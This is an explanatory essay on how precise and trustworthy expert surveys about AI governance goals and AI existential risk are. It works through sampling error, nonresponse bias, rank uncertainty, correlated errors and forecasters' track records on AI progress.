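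The Delphi team published its data, along with selected comments without names. In a field this small, published data can identify respondents even without names. Only two of the Delphi panel said they were based in Africa, and the author list gives people's affiliations. If a data file listed each respondent's region beside their ratings, a colleague might be able to work out who gave which ratings. Organisers can merge small groups or leave out such details, and they should tell respondents before the first question exactly what they will publish.

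Authors can release some of a survey's results and withhold the rest. For the 2022 survey, a public table could have given the wording of each goal and the number of people who chose each answer from −3 to +3. It would not have revealed any individual's opinions, and readers could have calculated the disagreement on every goal instead of relying on Aird's recollection of about 1.3.

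## What a small sample can and cannot show

Readers can roughly estimate the precision of the 2022 averages from the 107 responses and the standard deviation of about 1.3 that Aird gave on Hear This Idea. The calculations below assume that 1.3 applies to every goal and that all 107 people rated each one. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly right, because some goals divided people more than others and respondents often skip questions.

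### How precise one average is

Suppose the 107 respondents were a random sample from a very large group of specialists. A second random sample would have produced a slightly different average. The standard error measures how much such averages typically vary, and it equals the standard deviation *s* divided by the square root of the number of respondents *n*:

standard error = *s* / √*n* = 1.3 / √107 ≈ 0.13

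About 95% of random samples give an average within 1.96 standard errors of the true average, so the margin of error is about ±0.25. If a goal averaged +1.0 in the sample, the true average would probably lie between +0.75 and +1.25. That range is narrow enough to show that specialists are, on average, a little excited about the goal rather than neutral or very excited.

The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of respondents, so halving it would take four times as many people, or 428. That is more than Aird thought worked in AI governance and technical safety combined. The margin also grows with the spread of opinion. It would be ±0.15 with an assumed standard deviation of 0.8 and ±0.38 with one of 2.0, so authors should calculate it separately for each goal.

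The margin of error accounts only for chance differences in who ended up in the sample. It doesn't account for mistakes that respondents share or for the views of people who weren't invited.

### When the invited people are the whole group

Rethink Priorities heard from nearly half of the 229 people it invited. If a reader only wants to know what those 229 think, just 122 opinions are missing, and the average is more precise than the first calculation suggests. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the margin by the finite-population correction, where *N* is the size of the whole group:

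√((*N* − *n*) / (*N* − 1)) = √(122 / 228) ≈ 0.73

The margin then shrinks from ±0.25 to about ±0.18. If all 229 had answered, the correction would reduce the margin to zero, because the sample would include the whole group.

The correction is valid only for a question about those 229 people. It does not apply if a funder wants to know what specialists in general think, including those the authors had not heard of, or if anyone uses the 2022 answers as a guide to what specialists think in 2026.

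It also requires that the respondents were, in effect, a random sample of the list. Rethink Priorities invited everyone on the list, and 107 people chose to respond. If enthusiasts were more likely to respond, the average is too high, and neither ±0.25 nor ±0.18 includes that error.

### Comparing two goals

The same people rated every goal, which makes comparisons easier. Someone who gives high marks to everything raises both averages, and the effect largely cancels out when a reader subtracts one from the other. How much it cancels depends on the correlation *r* between the two sets of ratings, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall exactly together. The standard error of the gap between two averages is:

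√(*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*rs*₁*s*₂) / √*n*

With both standard deviations at 1.3 and an assumed correlation of 0.3, the standard error of the gap between the two goals' means is 1.54 / √107, or about 0.15. This gives a margin of about ±0.3, and a smaller gap does not show which goal specialists prefer. The margin would be ±0.35 if the correlation were zero and about ±0.22 if it were 0.6. Only someone with each person's answers to both goals can calculate the actual margin.

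Requiring that the two averages' own margins not overlap, as some readers do, is too strict a test here. If two goals average +1.0 and +1.4, their margins overlap (the first extends up to +1.25 and the second down to +1.15), but the gap of 0.4 is larger than 0.3 and would be fairly good evidence that specialists prefer the second.

### Why exact ranks mislead

The 0.3 rule works for a pair of goals the reader picked before seeing the results. But 53 goals make 53 × 52 ÷ 2 = 1,378 pairs, and anyone who looks through a ranked list is comparing many of them at once. If specialists as a whole liked all 53 goals equally, about 5% of the pairs, or 69, would still show a gap of 0.3 or more by chance. Under the same assumptions, the top goal would typically beat the bottom one by nearly half a point.

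Chandra and Xie (2025), in *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets*, note that rankings are especially likely to be wrong when the true values are close together. They also discuss the "winner's curse", which arises when someone picks the top performer and then uses the same data to judge how good it is. In the example of 53 equal goals, the top-ranked goal's average would be about a quarter of a point too high because luck helped it rank first.

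One remedy is to report a range of plausible ranks. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods*, developed a way of constructing these ranges, which statisticians call confidence sets. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, explain the steps and provide free software for them. For one goal on a list of 53, an analyst would:

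1. Compare the goal with each of the other 52, using a wider margin because there are 52 chances to make a mistake.
2. Count the goals that are clearly better and the goals that are clearly worse.
3. Report that the rank lies between the first count plus one and 53 minus the second.

If 4 goals are clearly better than a given goal and 25 are clearly worse (assumed numbers), that goal ranks somewhere from 5th to 28th. Comparing it with all 52 other goals requires a wider margin than a single comparison does, and the software finds that margin by simulation. A cruder method divides the 5% allowance for error by 52. With the assumed correlation of 0.3, this raises the threshold for a clear difference from 0.3 to about 0.5. Being right about the whole ranking at once requires a threshold of about 0.6.

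Chetverikov and colleagues tried the method on the mathematics scores of 37 countries in the 2018 PISA tests of 15-year-olds. The United Kingdom came 13th, but its true rank could have been anywhere from 7th to 23rd. Twelve countries could plausibly have belonged in the top five. Ranks at the ends of the table were more certain, and Colombia was almost surely last.

A ranking can give little information about which items belong at the top. A housing programme in Seattle and the surrounding county helped low-income families move to neighbourhoods ranked in the top third for upward mobility. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility Across Neighborhoods* (2022), a research brief from BFI at the University of Chicago, found that all but two of the area's 397 census tracts could have been in the top third. The programme may therefore have moved families between neighbourhoods whose estimated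 mobility differed mainly by chance. The brief also found that a ranking of the 50 most populous commuting zones in the United States held up well, so the problem is more with long lists of small places than with rankings in general.

The 2022 survey probably falls between these cases. If the 53 averages were evenly spaced from −0.5 to +1.6, neighbouring goals would be 0.04 apart. With a threshold of 0.5, each goal would be indistinguishable from the 12 on either side. The goal in 27th place could rank anywhere from 15th to 39th, and the top goal could be as low as 13th.

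It's therefore safer to sort goals into tiers, such as "could be among the best ten", than to publish exact ranks. Funders lose little, because few decisions depend on whether a goal came fourth or seventh. Aird's "top 15 ish" list was already a tier. But the last goal in one tier may be no better than the first in the next, so tiers are most useful for comparing goals that are far apart.

### What the people who didn't answer may think

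All the margins so far treat the 122 people who didn't respond as if they resembled the 107 who did. A reader can drop that assumption and see what remains. The average for the whole list is a weighted combination of the two groups:

full-list average = (107/229) × average of respondents + (122/229) × average of nonrespondents

Suppose a goal averaged +1.5 among respondents. If every nonrespondent would have answered −3, the full-list average would be 0.467 × 1.5 − 0.533 × 3, or about −0.9. If they would all have answered +3, it would be about +2.3. Without an assumption about the missing answers, the survey shows only that the average lies between those two numbers. That range is 3.2 points wide, about nine times as wide as the ±0.18 range.

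*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) traces this kind of agnostic analysis to a 1989 paper by the economist Charles Manski, and recommends starting with it because its conclusions are the most credible. Critics find it too cautious to be useful. The worst case here would require 122 specialists to agree that a popular goal is terrible, which nobody expects. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran used such worst-case bounds for surveys in 1953 but gave them up because they were often very conservative.

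The usual alternative is to assume that the people who didn't respond are like those who did, perhaps after adjusting for characteristics such as age. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024) describes this as the dominant practice among survey designers but calls the assumption implausible for voluntary surveys.

A moderate assumption is more helpful than either extreme. If nonrespondents would have averaged +0.5, one point lower than respondents, the full-list average would be about +0.97. The goal would still be popular, but less so than the respondents' average suggests.

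Readers can also calculate how different the nonrespondents would have to be to overturn a conclusion. If a goal averaged +1.5 among respondents, nonrespondents would have to average below −1.3, or 2.8 points lower, to bring the full-list average below zero, which seems unlikely. For a goal that averaged only +0.5, a difference of 0.9 would be enough. Nonresponse therefore probably doesn't account for the popularity of the leading goals, but it could change whether a middling goal's average is positive or negative.

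*How more answers can fail to help.* Inviting more people doesn't solve the problem if the same share of them stays silent. For yes-or-no questions, *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024) proposes a measure that covers both sampling and nonresponse:

½ √((response rate)² / *n* + (nonresponse rate)²)

With 107 answers and a 47% response rate, the typical error in the worst case is about 27 percentage points, compared with 5 for the same number of answers and no nonresponse. This is comparable to a standard error, not a 95% margin of error. Doubling both the invitations and the answers would leave it at about 27 points, because nearly all of it comes from nonresponse.

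A formula that the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published in 2018 shows why. As *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) sets it out, the error in an average is:

*ρ* × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × *σ*

Here *ρ* is the correlation between responding and the answer a person would give, *f* is the share of the population that responded, and *σ* is the population's standard deviation. If responding is unrelated to opinion, *ρ* will typically be about 0.07 above or below zero for a list of 229 people. In the example where nonrespondents are one point less supportive, it is about 0.36, and the 107 answers would be no more accurate than a random sample of about seven people.

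The error also depends heavily on the size of the population. With *σ* at 1.3 and an assumed correlation *ρ* of 0.1, the error is about 0.14 if the 229 are the whole population, but about 0.7 if the 107 are meant to represent 3,000 specialists. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes that even a small correlation can severely reduce the effective sample size when the population is large.

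Pollsters can calculate *ρ* after an election because they learn how everyone voted. No one will ever have a full count of expert opinion on AI governance, so researchers can't calculate *ρ* for these surveys. The formula also assumes that people's recorded answers are their real opinions. *Big data, big problems* (2021) warns that the formula doesn't directly apply when the answers contain measurement error, as they would if respondents misunderstood a vaguely worded goal.

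The best remedy is to follow up with some of the people who didn't answer. Suppose the researchers picked 20 of the 122 nonrespondents at random, asked each about only three goals, and got a reply from all of them. Those 20 replies would be more useful than another hundred from volunteers, because the full-list average for those goals would then have a margin of about ±0.3 without assuming that nonrespondents resemble respondents.

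### Two surveys from 2021

In May 2023, AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* listed only two surveys of AI safety and governance specialists on the risks from advanced AI. Both came out in mid-2021 and surveyed people from several of the same organisations, but their results differed widely.

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, surveyed people at MIRI, OpenAI and other organisations, recruiting partly through representatives. The survey went to about 117 people, and 44 (38%) responded. The 117 was partly a guess, because a colleague had posted the OpenAI invitation in a channel with 85 members and estimated how many of them qualified. Respondents gave the probability that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. The median was 30% and the mean 40%.

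The other was Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), which went to 135 researchers in August 2020 and received 75 responses (56%). The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, and the mean was 23%. The survey's definition included war and deliberate misuse, which Bensinger's question left out, so its figures should have been higher than his.

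Chance is unlikely to explain the 17-point gap between the two surveys. If the standard deviation was 30 percentage points in both (an assumed figure), two random samples of these sizes from the same population would differ by at least 17 points less than 1% of the time. People involved in both surveys discussed other possible causes.

Of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked, five (19%) were at MIRI. Those five gave a mean estimate of 80%, while the 22 from other organisations gave a mean of 28%, so the five raised the average of the 27 by about ten points. In the scenarios survey, only one of the 43 people who gave an affiliation was from MIRI.

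MIRI staff made up about 15% of the people invited and 19% of the 27 respondents who said where they worked, so they were not necessarily much keener to respond than others. Weighting them at 15% would lower the average for those 27 by about two points. However, another 17 respondents didn't say where they worked, and some of them may also have been from MIRI.

Even the 22 people from other organisations had a median of 26%, well above 10%, so MIRI respondents can't account for the whole difference. The invitation lists also differed in that Bensinger's included OpenAI and DeepMind, while the scenarios survey reached more small groups and independent researchers. Bensinger had been arguing publicly that the risk was high, and he thought this might have influenced people who followed the discussion.

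The answer format may also have mattered. Bensinger let people type any probability, while the scenarios survey had a menu with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, which could have made low answers seem more normal. Nobody established how much each of these factors contributed. The margin of error doesn't account for any of them, and a reader who had seen only one of the surveys would have had no warning that they might have affected the results.

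Clarke and colleagues mainly wanted to know how AI would cause an existential catastrophe, if it did. They described five scenarios, including a single hostile superintelligence, a war that AI made worse, and deliberate misuse. The mean probabilities for the five ranged from 15% to 18%, and "other scenarios" got 25%. For the superintelligence scenario, answers lay 13 points from the mean on average, which implies a margin of at least ±3 points with 75 respondents. The data therefore can't rank the five scenarios, so they belong in one tier. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* also concluded that none of them stood out.

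Respondents disagreed about the scenarios even though the averages were similar. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios. Clarke and colleagues considered this disagreement their key result.

Astral Codex Ten also noted that these respondents had dedicated their careers to AI risk and so were already worried about it. Earlier surveys had invited AI experts in general, but nonresponse could have skewed their results, since people who found the subject silly might not have replied.

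### Subgroups and skipped questions

Splitting respondents into groups leaves fewer people in each, so the estimates are less precise. If, for example, 30 of the 107 respondents in 2022 were technical researchers and 77 were not, the margin of error for the technical group would be about ±0.47, and the gap between the groups would have to exceed about 0.55 to be convincing. Even if the groups had identical views, an analyst who tested all 53 goals would expect two or three gaps that large by chance.

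Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five organisations would see more than a 10% chance of catastrophe from too little technical research. In his survey, 11 of 19 (58%) did. With 19 answers, the margin of error is about ±22 points, so the true share could have been anywhere from about 36% to 80%. Bensinger accepted that the result cast some doubt on his prediction, though he thought opinions had probably shifted since he first made it in 2017.

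The same caution applies when only a few people rate each item. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, each research area received about five assessments. If these had a standard deviation of 1 (an assumed figure), the margin of error would be about ±1.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, using a multiplier of 2.78 instead of 1.96 because there are so few answers. With a margin that wide, the order of the top areas would be largely due to chance.

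Skipped questions have a similar effect. The 51 people in GovAI's 2023 survey could have given 2,550 ratings of its 50 statements, but the paper reports 2,285. The missing tenth were skipped statements, "I don't know" answers or both. People tend to skip items they find confusing or irrelevant, so those who do rate an item may be its supporters. Missing ratings would do little harm if they were spread evenly.

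If 80 of the 107 respondents in 2022 had rated a goal (80 is an assumed number), its margin of error would rise only from ±0.25 to ±0.28. The worst-case bounds would widen more, because 149 people's opinions would be missing instead of 122. An analyst comparing two goals should use only the ratings from people who rated both. Otherwise one goal may score higher just because harsh raters skipped it.

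### Mean or median

The median is the middle answer when answers are sorted. For probabilities, it often differs a lot from the mean because a few people give very high numbers. In a group of 75, one person changing their answer from 10% to 100% raises the mean by 1.2 percentage points and usually doesn't change the median. This helps explain how the scenarios survey could have a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. Survey reports should include both, since the median describes a typical respondent and the mean gives weight to the most worried.

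The mean is a better summary than the median here. On a scale from −3 to +3, no single respondent can move the mean very far. The median will nearly always be a whole number, so dozens of the 53 goals would tie. It can also hide opposition. If 54 people rated a goal +2 and 53 rated it −3, the median would be +2, although the mean would be about −0.5 and nearly half the respondents would have given the lowest possible rating. However, the mean treats the step from "neutral" to "a little excited" as equal to the step from "moderately" to "very", and respondents may not see those steps as equal.

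### How to report a result

A full report on one goal needs only a few lines. All the numbers in this example are invented:

The survey team invited 229 specialists, and 107 responded. Of these, 98 rated the goal *Pay for independent tests of AI models before their release*, six chose "I don't know" and three skipped it. On the scale from −3 to +3, the number of people choosing each answer was 1, 3, 8, 16, 28, 30 and 12, which gives a mean of +1.1, a median of +1 and a standard deviation of 1.3. The margin of error on the mean is ±0.26 if the 98 are a random sample of a large field, or ±0.20 if they are a random sample of the 229. Neither margin accounts for differences between people who answered and people who did not. The mean for all 229 lies between −1.2 and +2.2, depending on the views of the other 131, and is positive unless those 131 average below −0.8. The goal ranked ninth of 53,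 with a plausible range of 3rd to 24th, which puts it in the upper tier.

About seven in ten of the specialists who rated independent testing would welcome more money for it, and one in eight would be worried. This is a more accurate summary than saying that experts rank the goal ninth.

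## How far to trust the respondents' judgement

A survey can measure specialists' average opinion precisely and still mislead a funder, because most of them may be wrong in the same way. How much weight to give their ratings depends on how well they can judge which goals reduce existential risk, and nobody has been able to test that directly.

### What would make someone an expert

People become reliable judges of something by learning about it, practising, and finding out how their judgements turned out. Weather forecasters do all three. They learn within a day whether it rained, so those who keep overestimating the chance of rain soon notice.

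Specialists in existential risk know the subject, and those who award grants or advise governments also have practical experience. But they get almost no feedback on whether achieving a goal reduced the risk. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe over ten years is 10%, and a chip security programme cuts it to 9%. If the ten years pass without a catastrophe, the programme's supporters and critics learn almost nothing about its effect, because that was likely with or without the programme.

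Specialists get feedback on smaller questions, such as whether a bill passed or how soon AI systems learned to do a particular task. Rating an intermediate goal involves judging whether money helps to achieve it and whether achieving it reduces existential risk. Specialists can check the first judgement against events, but not the second.

*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology, makes a similar complaint about estimates of existential risk. They object that these estimates don't come from any validated model or method. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises a panel of experts who forecast AI progress. They also argue that a government limiting people's freedom owes those people an explanation, which a probability alone can't provide. A foundation spending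 its own money has less to justify, but a rating of +2 is the same kind of untested judgement, so the foundation should still want to know the reasons behind it.

### Reasons to defer and reasons to hesitate

Specialists have thought about the problem much longer than anyone else a funder could ask. They also know which options exist and, as Aird's examples showed, how well-meant work can backfire.

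A funder who ignores the specialists still has to rely on someone's guess, usually their own. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers, makes this point about policy in *FAQ*, a defence of the surveys' methods. Grace argues that every policy decision is an implicit bet about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. Grace thinks that such guesses should usually prompt closer analysis and that nobody should act on the exact numbers.

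The main reason to hesitate is that people who find the arguments for existential risk convincing are the most likely to enter the field. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) suggests how strong this kind of selection can be. Before an event on the subject at Harvard, the audience put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average, whereas AI researchers in a 2023 survey averaged 16.2% on a similar question. Question wording, answer format or AI progress between the two surveys may explain part of the gap, but people who attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

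Views also differ between academic fields. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while technical researchers put it at around 7%.

Selecting respondents who are worried about AI risk doesn't necessarily distort their ranking of goals. If they all think the risk is twice as high as it is, they may overrate the benefits of every goal by about the same factor, which would leave the order unchanged. The error matters more to someone choosing between work on AI risk and work on, say, malaria.

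Respondents' reasons for joining the field distort a ranking when they also lead respondents to favour particular goals. Someone who became worried after reading about US–China rivalry may rate diplomacy highly, while someone who came from machine learning may favour technical research. Astral Codex Ten reported a slight tendency of this kind in the 2021 scenarios survey. Policy specialists worried more about war and misuse, and technical specialists more about AI systems pursuing the wrong objectives. The gap seemed to be roughly 10% against 15%.

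Specialists also influence one another after they join the field. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the non-profits that focus on existential risk "a small world", and notes that two of the specialists it quotes are married to each other. People in the field read the same essays, and many depend on the same few funders. If a large funder finds one school of thought unconvincing, people who hold that view will struggle to find jobs and some will leave. A later survey may then find more agreement even though nobody has changed their mind.

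### What AI researchers outside the field believe

One way to check for selection effects is to survey people whose careers are not in AI risk. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 responded. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% on most versions of the question and 10% on one. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Respondents also broadly agreed that research on reducing the risks from AI should have higher priority, which is the closest these surveys come to rating a goal.

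AI Impacts collected the newest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, 10% of those invited responded, and the analysis used answers from 1,580 people. The median on the general question rose from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median straight from 5% to 10%. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used.

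The researchers disagreed widely. A quarter put the risk at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concludes that outsiders can generally trust experts who agree, but that this field "can't agree on anything". A commenter replied that chances of 2% and 17% would call for much the same policies, since both are far too high. If the commenter is right, a funder can use specialists' opinions about goals without first settling how large the risk is.

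Answers also depend heavily on wording. In the 2024 survey, the median date for a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but for a 50% chance of every occupation being automated, it was 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. It adds that AI researchers may be a selected group, since people optimistic about what AI can achieve are more likely to work on it.

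Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections to the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. Some told respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task, and he thought almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, of the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the six venues did not include the main conferences on AI ethics. Other critics noted that AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and other supporters of effective altruism.

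Grace replied that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of people who answered one question reached the end, which means few people can have left in protest at the questions on extinction. Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median answer was also 5%, so people who took part because they were already worried can't explain the result. Grace also said that money for such surveys was easy to find, which left little reason to please funders.

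This is a good answer to the charge that worried people inflated the median, but if people who can hardly remember considering the subject give the same median as everyone else, 5% may just be a number that feels suitably small. Grace mentions a study in which people's estimates of extinction risk fell nearly a million-fold when they saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Grace knows of no other study that has found this effect, and doubts that the AI researchers meant anything so small, because many of them chose 10% or more.

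Dietterich's broader complaint was that most respondents don't analyse the risks carefully before answering. Grace accepts that the forecasts are inconsistent and unreliable, but thinks they still disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. The forecasts also show that concern isn't limited to people who chose a career in AI risk.

### Does knowledge bring concern, or concern bring study?

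AI researchers might agree more with AI safety specialists if they knew more about the subject. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and analysed answers from 111 AI experts. The survey asked how well they knew several ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. Only 21% knew the term at least fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it.

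The least concerned experts knew the fewest of these ideas. For example, Field asked about scalable oversight, which means ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than people. Of the experts who knew this term well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research. If so, specialists are worried partly because they know something that other AI researchers don't, which is a reason to defer to them. But the causation could also run the other way, since someone who thinks the danger is imaginary has little reason to learn the vocabulary. In that case, the link between knowing the vocabulary and being worried wouldn't be evidence that the danger is real.

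The survey results can't show which explanation is right. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Some of the correlation may come from the safety researchers, who made up about 9% of the sample. Most of them had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey, and they were the most familiar with the terms and the most worried. Recalculating the correlation without them would show whether it holds among other AI researchers.

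Field also ran a small experiment in which each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, and the texts had no clearly different effects. This is only slight evidence against the idea that knowledge brings concern, because a few minutes of reading is very different from years of study, and only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each text.

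The most worried experts knew slightly less than other experts about standard machine-learning methods. This is a reason to invite engineers to rate the technical goals in a survey, even if they have never heard of instrumental convergence.

### Track records on AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress test judgement more directly, because some have already proved right or wrong. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast short-term events and long-term risks. Some were subject experts and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. The tournament had four stages and rewarded participants for accuracy and for explanations that improved others' forecasts.

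Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat simple rules that assumed nothing would change or that the current trend would continue.

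Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI. In July 2025 AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given this a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four such AI results, the average probability was 24.6% among experts and 9.7% among superforecasters. The forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general, because they expected green hydrogen to be cheaper and carbon capture to be more widespread than they turned out to be.

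In the tournament, accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risks, so a funder can't use it to decide whose opinions about existential risk to adopt. Those opinions can differ widely. A separate project run by the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all subject experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

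The institute has since set up a panel that regularly makes forecasts about AI. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous maths problems that each carry a $1 million prize.

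AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 had not expected such a result until about 2054. Todd, a writer on the expert panel, scored forecasts covering the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

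People who specialise in AI risk can also overestimate how fast AI will progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described AI taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, checked its early predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%.

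Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for a very hard mathematics test was 40% and the best AI score was 40.7%. The largest miss was on a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 62% and AI scored 82%. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked 32 milestones from the 2016 survey of AI researchers and found that the forecasts were "just right" at first glance.

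Todd's results are less decisive than the number of questions suggests, because many of the answers depended on how fast AI advanced. It advanced faster than expected, so the experts' lead is closer to one success than to a dozen. Someone who expected rapid progress for a bad reason would also have done well on nearly all the questions. If progress had stalled in 2025, superforecasters would probably have beaten the experts on the same list.

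Knowing how fast AI is advancing helps a respondent judge whether there is time for a treaty that takes ten years, but not whether the treaty would work.

### Predicting what an intervention will do

Economists have tested experts on a task closer to rating goals. Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, had 208 academic experts forecast how 15 different payments and messages would affect people's effort at a dull typing task. The average forecast was fairly accurate and beat 96% of individual experts. Experts with more citations or more senior posts did no better.

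The experts predicted the size of each effect better than non-experts did, but they were no better at ranking the 15 treatments. This is discouraging for surveys of intermediate goals, because funders mostly want to know which goals are best.

Forecasts of this kind sometimes fail altogether. *Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science* (Milkman et al., 2021) compared 54 programmes that encouraged more than 60,000 gym members to exercise. Outside judges could not predict which programmes would work best.

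Both tasks were much easier than judging a goal in AI governance. The experts were predicting how individuals would behave over minutes or weeks, many similar experiments already existed, and everyone agreed on what to measure. Specialists rating a chip registry must predict how governments and companies would respond over several years, and how those responses would change the chance of an event that has never happened. Their ratings are therefore probably less accurate than the forecasts in either study. The typing study suggests averaging the ratings instead of following one admired specialist, and not giving extra weight to famous respondents.

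### Errors that everyone shares

Averaging works because people make different mistakes. If one respondent overrates a goal and another underrates it, the two errors partly cancel. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But if every forecast underestimates the speed of progress, the average will too.

Here a respondent's error means the gap between their rating and the one they would give if they knew everything relevant. Let *ρ* be the correlation between any two respondents' errors, and *n* the number of answers. The answers are then worth only this many independent ones:

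*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With 107 answers and an assumed *ρ* of 0.2, the effective sample size is 107 / (1 + 106 × 0.2) = 107 / 22.2, or about 5. The 2022 survey would then have been about as informative as asking five people who had formed their views independently, without reading the same essays or working for the same organisations.

An error that everyone makes moves all the ratings together, so it doesn't affect their spread. The standard deviation of 1.3 therefore measures only the part of the error that differs between respondents. This treats all disagreement as error, although some of it may come from different values. With *ρ* at 0.2, the individual part makes up 80% of the variance and the shared part 20%. The variance of the shared part is therefore a quarter of 1.3², or 0.42, and its standard deviation is 0.65.

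Averaging 107 answers reduces the individual part of the error from 1.3 to 0.13 but leaves the shared part at 0.65. The average's error therefore has a standard deviation of √(0.13² + 0.65²), or about 0.66. The table repeats the calculation for other assumed values of *ρ*.

| Assumed correlation between errors | Number of independent answers that 107 are worth | Standard deviation of the average's error |
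|---|---|---|
| 0 | 107 | 0.13 |
| 0.05 | 17 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 1.07 |

All five rows are consistent with the same answers, so no analysis of the ratings alone can show which row is right. The usual margin of error, ±0.25, assumes the first row is right. If the row for 0.2 is right, the margin is about ±1.3, and a goal that averaged +1.0 could deserve a rating anywhere from about −0.3 to +2.3.

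More respondents from the same community would hardly help. With *ρ* at 0.2, adding 100 more would raise the number of independent answers from 4.8 to 4.9, and it could never exceed 5 however many people responded. Ten outsiders would help far more. If their errors correlated at 0.2 with one another but not with the specialists' errors, they would be equivalent to about 3.6 independent answers. This assumes that each outsider's judgement is as good as a specialist's, which may not be true of someone new to the subject. Even so, the calculation is a strong argument for including some well-informed people from other networks, and for reporting their average separately so that the larger group doesn't outweigh it.

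A single report can lead many respondents to the same error. In November 2026 the research group METR concluded that AI development at Anthropic was already, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones calls this the most influential new evidence behind the field's growing alarm, but Anthropic had removed the most important data from the published version. If a survey went out the following week, hundreds of specialists might adjust their ratings in the same way because of a figure that almost none of them could check. Their agreement would add little to the evidence in the report.

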